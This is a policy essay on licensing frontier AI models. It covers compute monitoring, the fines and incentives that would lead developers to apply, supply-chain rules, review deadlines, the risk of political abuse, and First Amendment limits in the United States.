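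To finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days without exceeding the American threshold of about 750 H100s at any site, a developer would need at least 43 sites, and it would be difficult to keep that many contracts secret. A 10^25 FLOP run would need only five sites in the same time. The rule would probably treat sites that share a training run as linked, but an operator who sees only one site may have no way to know that others are involved.

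Monitoring compute becomes less effective when developers can train frontier models with less of it. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Some plans would let developers share better algorithms, assuming that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if a small, unmonitored cluster is enough.

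Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered most of Anthropic's models but not necessarily the strongest. He considered a case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and newer methods cut the requirement to a third. Matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, or about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. These figures are guesses. A model can be near the frontier without having the ability that worries the authority, so the relevant figure is the least compute anyone needs to produce that ability.

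An authority could respond by lowering the threshold for reports, but its workload would rise quickly. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could form about 600 clusters of 32,000 H100-equivalents, or about 27,000 clusters of 750. Most of the smaller clusters would be doing harmless work. The authority would need to combine cloud reports with other evidence, such as whistleblower reports or the appearance of a capable model with no recorded training run.

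Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability halves each year while the supply of new computing power grows 2.5-fold, the share of new supply that a developer needs falls by 80% each year. Chip controls are therefore better suited to slowing development of the next and largest models than to keeping an existing ability out of reach.

Checks on chips and cloud services can also limit how widely an unlicensed developer uses its model. A company that trains in secret may still need thousands of chips to serve many customers or run large numbers of agents, as Moonshot's slow service in 2025 suggests. Cloud reports should therefore count the chips a customer uses to run models as well as those it uses to train them.

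## Setting penalties and incentives so that developers apply

Checks on chips and cloud services make it more likely that an authority will catch an unlicensed developer. Whether developers apply for licences also depends on what happens to those it catches, and on what a licence costs. A developer that cares only about profit will apply when:

*K* + *D* × *v* < *p* × *L*

*K* is the cost of fees and tests, *D* is the delay in days, and *v* is the profit the developer loses per day of delay. *L* is the developer's loss if it is penalised for going without a licence, and *p* is the chance of that penalty.

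Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a day and the review takes 30 days. Applying would cost the developer $600 million in lost earnings, not counting fees. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day. Even if the developer were certain to be fined that amount every day for a year, it would pay $365 million, so it would save $235 million by ignoring the law.

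Whether the developer should apply depends on the cost of delay. If half of the $20 million is spent on running the model, the delay costs $300 million and the developer should apply. It would lose even less if customers kept paying for its previous model during the review. But the wait can be longer than the official review. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) points out that a public release typically follows a further period in which only trusted partners have the model. If that took another 30 days, the original cost of $600 million would double to $1.2 billion.

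The table compares several penalties with the original $600 million cost of applying.

| Consequence of releasing without a licence | Expected cost | Does the developer apply? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day for a year, certain | $365 million | No |
| $10 million a day for a year, certain | $3.65 billion | Yes |
| $10 million a day for a year, 10% chance | $365 million | No |
| 90-day halt ordered by a court, certain | $1.8 billion | Yes |
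| 90-day halt ordered by a court, 25% chance | $450 million | No |
| Customers worth $2 million a day leave for a year | $730 million | Yes |

A well-known company that openly sells an unlicensed model is almost certain to face a penalty. The chance is much lower if the company uses it only internally or has understated the model's training compute.

Under a daily fine, a developer could also release its model and apply for a licence on the same day, then pay the fine only for the 30 days of the review. If the fine were $1 million a day and the model made a profit of $20 million a day, the developer would pay $30 million and earn $600 million. To prevent this, the daily fine has to exceed the daily profit. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order would only match the profit in this example, and the FRONTIER Act's $10 million would be half of it.

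An injunction, a court order to stop selling the model, automatically costs the developer more when the model is more profitable. But a halt that lasts only as long as the review would have taken may not be enough to make developers apply, because a developer that skips the review has already earned money it would have lost by applying. Without a fine, the halt has to last longer than the review's length divided by the chance of being caught. If that chance is 50%, a 30-day review requires a halt of more than 60 days.

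Courts normally grant an injunction only if the harm would be irreparable and money would not make up for it. To get an injunction enforcing an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, the government would need to show only that someone had violated the order or was about to. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer break it, which could include a cloud company that kept the model running.

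The Act also sets a prison sentence of up to ten years for wilfully violating an order. A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but its executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. Prosecutors would have to prove that the violation was wilful, so the criminal penalty is more useful against open defiance than against a disputed compute estimate.

None of these penalties works well on a developer with little to lose. A start-up that has spent nearly all its money on training cannot pay $365 million. If it publishes the model's weights, an injunction cannot retrieve them.

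### Reasons to apply that don't depend on inspectors

A developer that plans to release more models will need the authority's approval again. Suppose the authority takes 30 days to review a model from a developer it trusts and 60 days for one that has previously released a model without a licence. In the earlier example, the extra 30 days would cost the distrusted developer $600 million per release. If the developer values each later release 10% less because it is further away, the delays to its next two releases would cost it $540 million and $486 million. The total of $1.026 billion exceeds the $600 million it saved by not applying the first time.

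The threat of penalties may already be pushing developers to comply with informal licensing in the United States. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 came two weeks after the government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat to other developers. It quotes Sam Altman calling the limited launch "bad news" and saying that OpenAI had planned open access. His comments make it less likely that OpenAI simply preferred a cautious launch, though they don't prove that the company feared retaliation.

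Future reviews matter less to a developer that expects its next model to be decisive. If a company thinks that model will automate most of its research, it may care little about how officials treat later ones. An authority therefore shouldn't rely on developers wanting its goodwill when it comes to the models that worry it most.

Customers can also give developers a reason to apply for a licence. If large buyers refused unlicensed models, a developer that didn't apply would lose sales even if no official investigated it. Insurers could make buyers refuse, as they in effect do with unlicensed medicines. In the table's example, losing a tenth of its income for a year would be enough to make the developer apply. The authority would need to publish a list of licensed models so that buyers could check. The FRONTIER Act's public register of developers would not show which models are licensed, since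 registering requires no approval.

Employees can see how a company uses a model internally, even when buyers can't. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger federal protection for whistleblowers by the time approval regulation begins. Suppose 100 people know about an unlicensed model and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 63%. If protection against dismissal and lawsuits raises each person's chance to 3%, the chance of a report rises to 95%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real figures would differ, but a small increase in each person's willingness to report can make a large secret project much more likely to be exposed.

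### Rewarding safer models

A minimum safety level gives developers no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a competition. Developers submit their models by a deadline, and the regulator rejects those below the minimum. It then pairs the remaining models at random and rewards the developer of the safer model in each pair with, for example, a tax credit or a faster review. Every model that meets the minimum can be released, whether or not it wins.

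The scheme is an all-pay auction, in which bidders pay even if they lose, because a developer cannot recover what it spent on safety. Let *c* be the cost of reaching the minimum and *r* the value a developer places on the reward. If *F*(*z*) is the share of developers who value the reward at *z* or less, the most profitable amount to spend on safety is:

*c* + *r* × *F*(*r*) − ∫₀^*r* *F*(*z*) d*z*

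This is more than *c* whenever the reward has some value. For example, suppose reaching the minimum costs $100 million and developers value the reward at amounts spread evenly between zero and $40 million. A developer that values it at $20 million should spend $105 million, and one that values it at $40 million should spend $120 million.

In simulations, the competition raised participation by up to 15% and spending on safety by up to 20%, compared with a pass mark alone. Participation barely changed when the pass mark was very cheap to meet, because nearly everyone took part anyway, or very expensive, because almost nobody did.

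The result depends on two stated assumptions, that developers and the regulator test models on the same kind of data and that a safer model always costs more to produce. The analysis also assumes that the regulator can keep every failed or unsubmitted model off the market. "Participation" therefore means choosing to enter the market, so the 15% figure doesn't measure how many developers would stop bypassing a licence.

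The earlier example shows roughly how large a reward would have to be to make a developer apply. The developer saved $235 million by paying the fine instead of applying. A guaranteed 12-day cut in its review would be worth $240 million, just enough to make applying the better choice. If it had only an even chance of winning the faster review, the cut would have to be 24 days. A smaller benefit for every applicant that meets a high standard might attract more developers than a prize for half of them.

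Fixed submission deadlines are also a problem. Under Bornstein and colleagues' proposal, developers that miss a deadline must wait for the next auction. If auctions took place every three months and developers finished their models at random times, the average wait would be about 45 days before the review began. For a model earning $20 million a day, that delay would cost $900 million, much more than most rewards could offset.

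### Rules for only part of the supply chain

For many AI products, a developer trains a general model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of the model, the developer first pays for some level of safety, and the specialist can then add more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Costs rise with the square of the improvement, so each additional improvement costs more than the last.

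If the developer and the specialist have equal costs and share revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 without regulation, giving a final safety level of 0.50. If the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist will have to make up the difference. The final level falls to 0.49, and the developer makes more money than before. The same formulas give this result for any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50, so a badly chosen one could reduce safety by up to a quarter.

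Requirements on both companies can do much better. In one of the paper's examples, the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise the product to 1. Safety doubles, and with equal sharing each company's profit rises by a third. Both would have gained from this arrangement without a law, but neither could trust the other to keep spending once it had done its own part. A company that asks for regulation may therefore have reasons other than keeping out competitors.

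Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these costs, some weak requirement will backfire whenever the two companies share revenue. But they assume that customers pay for safety and that penalties are strict enough to make everyone comply. Customers may pay little to prevent a cyberattack on somebody else, and a specialist might use an unlicensed model to avoid a costly rule. The result is therefore better evidence against placing all the duties on companies that adapt models than it is for any particular safety level.

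### What happens when the deadline passes

The burden of applying depends heavily on how long a review can last. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the government had not finished its review within 30 days, or 60 with an extension. Older drug law also made the regulator responsible for acting in time. *Certified Safe* notes that the 1938 Act gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, a limit that Congress extended to 180 days in 1962.

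Approving models by default when the authority misses its deadline limits the developer's losses, but it rewards developers for submitting more versions than the authority can examine. Suppose the authority can examine 10 models before the deadline and a developer submits 15 versions, so five are approved unexamined. If only one version is dangerous and officials choose which to examine at random, it has a one-in-three chance of being among those five. Refusal by default would remove this incentive, but it would let officials block a model by doing nothing. Officials are more likely to be blamed for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a harmless one, so they would have little reason to hurry.

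A law could reduce both problems by limiting how many applications a developer can have pending and pausing the deadline while the developer owes the authority documents. The default could also depend on the type of release. A provider can withdraw a hosted model, so the law could allow its release if the deadline passes without a decision, perhaps to a limited number of customers at first. Nobody can recall published weights, so their release could wait for a decision.

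The FRONTIER Act would instead set deadlines for the government's restrictions. Emergency orders would expire, and the Secretary of Commerce would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift one. The Secretary could not replace an expired provisional order with another based on the same facts. These deadlines would make it harder for the department to keep a model off the market through inaction, but if it were understaffed, it might have to let a justified order expire.

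### Incumbents, retaliation and delay

Licensing can favour large companies because some of its costs are the same for companies of any size. If tests and paperwork cost $20 million, a company with annual revenue of $7.3 billion would spend 0.3% of its revenue on a licence, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. Secret standards could make this worse. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warns that even the voluntary American review, with its classified tests, could favour established developers.

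The usual way to reduce the burden on newcomers is to exempt smaller companies or give them fewer duties. The FRONTIER Act would do this in tiers and let officials raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Higher thresholds would spare more newcomers but also miss more models trained by small or efficient developers. An authority could instead keep dangerous small models in scope and pay for their tests, which would remove part of the newcomers' disadvantage.

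Political abuse is harder to prevent, and critics on different sides of American politics worry about it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects officials with power over releases to punish companies they dislike. The progressive Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. It also describes a president holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's that he had invested in.

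These examples are hypothetical, but the government has acted in secret. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. The government had also not disclosed its June order against Anthropic when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined it. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a justified restriction from retaliation.

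Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considers the informal American process worse in some ways than a formal one. A process set up by Congress would at least give public reasons and allow appeals. Cato's objection is therefore stronger against unwritten powers than against a statute with good safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act contains several such safeguards. A final order would need a written finding with its factual basis, and every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. The Secretary would have to lift an order once those conditions were met and send Congress a copy of each order within three days. At a hearing, the developer could see all the information behind the order.

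The safeguards are weakest at the start. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, and could choose the official who ran the hearing. A provisional order could last 45 days, which would cost the developer in the earlier example $900 million. A court could overturn a final order only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful. Requiring a judge's approval first, as Anthropic proposes, would avoid this but take longer.

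A third objection is that licensing slows innovation without making anyone safer. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, notes that federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while AI companies develop models in months. He argues that licensing would burden American companies while attackers used foreign or open-weight models. He would rather give the government's AI testing centre more money and fix the insecure software that makes attacks possible.

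A review lasting years would be unworkable, but that is a reason to set a short deadline more than a reason to reject any review. The availability of foreign models is a better objection, though how strong it is depends on how long users must wait for a foreign equivalent. Castro's proposals are useful with or without licensing. Fixing insecure software would also make a short delay more valuable, because defenders could do more with the time.

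### What the US Constitution allows

Castro also compares requiring approval for AI models to requiring approval for speech before publication. American courts have long resisted rules that stop speech in advance, called prior restraints, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or an AI model's output counts as speech.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat the parts of a model differently. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, but probably not the weights, because they are machine instructions that nobody reads to learn another person's ideas. It probably also protects text that people use a model to produce, so a developer could argue that a licensing rule restricts its users' speech even if the weights have no protection.

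The main software precedent for challenging a licensing rule on free-speech grounds is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein contested a requirement to get a licence before exporting his encryption program. A federal court agreed that his code was speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts. Judges have since upheld several restrictions on software because of what it does, including export controls on a program that simulates nuclear reactions.

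If a court did treat releasing a model as speech, a licence could still be lawful. Mark and Scher say that it would generally need four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing a model
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal

The informal American process would do badly on this test because it had no known standard, as Hyperdimensional noted in June. The American AI Security Act's deadline would help with promptness, but the Commerce Department would still have to write clear standards. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government, but its weakness is that it limits court review of provisional orders. A developer that accepted the law but believed a particular order was punishing it for its views might have to wait for a final order to get fuller review.

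How strictly a court would examine the rule depends on what the tests measure. A rule that ignores the content of speech must be substantially related to an important government interest, but one aimed at particular content must be narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, which is much harder to show. Testing whether a model tries to escape its developer's control looks more like a test of conduct than of content, while the reverse is true of testing whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon.

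A licensing requirement could survive even the stricter standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from teaching terrorist organisations how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that those organisations were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support restrictions on models that help people make biological weapons, but that some judges may find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract. A narrow licence based on specific dangers would therefore be more likely to be upheld than one based on a model's general ability.

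An outright ban on publishing AI research would face a harder test, because the government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Legislators therefore have much less freedom to slow the spread of better training methods than to license finished models.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that the executive branch would almost certainly need new legislation from Congress to create a full licensing system. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, might in theory let the president reserve scarce chips for developers that met licensing conditions. But no president has used the act to allocate goods since the end of the Cold War, and using it for licensing would be unprecedented.

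Export law is a more practical tool, as the order against Anthropic showed, but it generally doesn't apply to software that its developer has published without restrictions. Harvard Law Review links this exception to the First Amendment's protection of access to information. Export law may therefore let a government restrict a hosted model but give it much less power over published weights.
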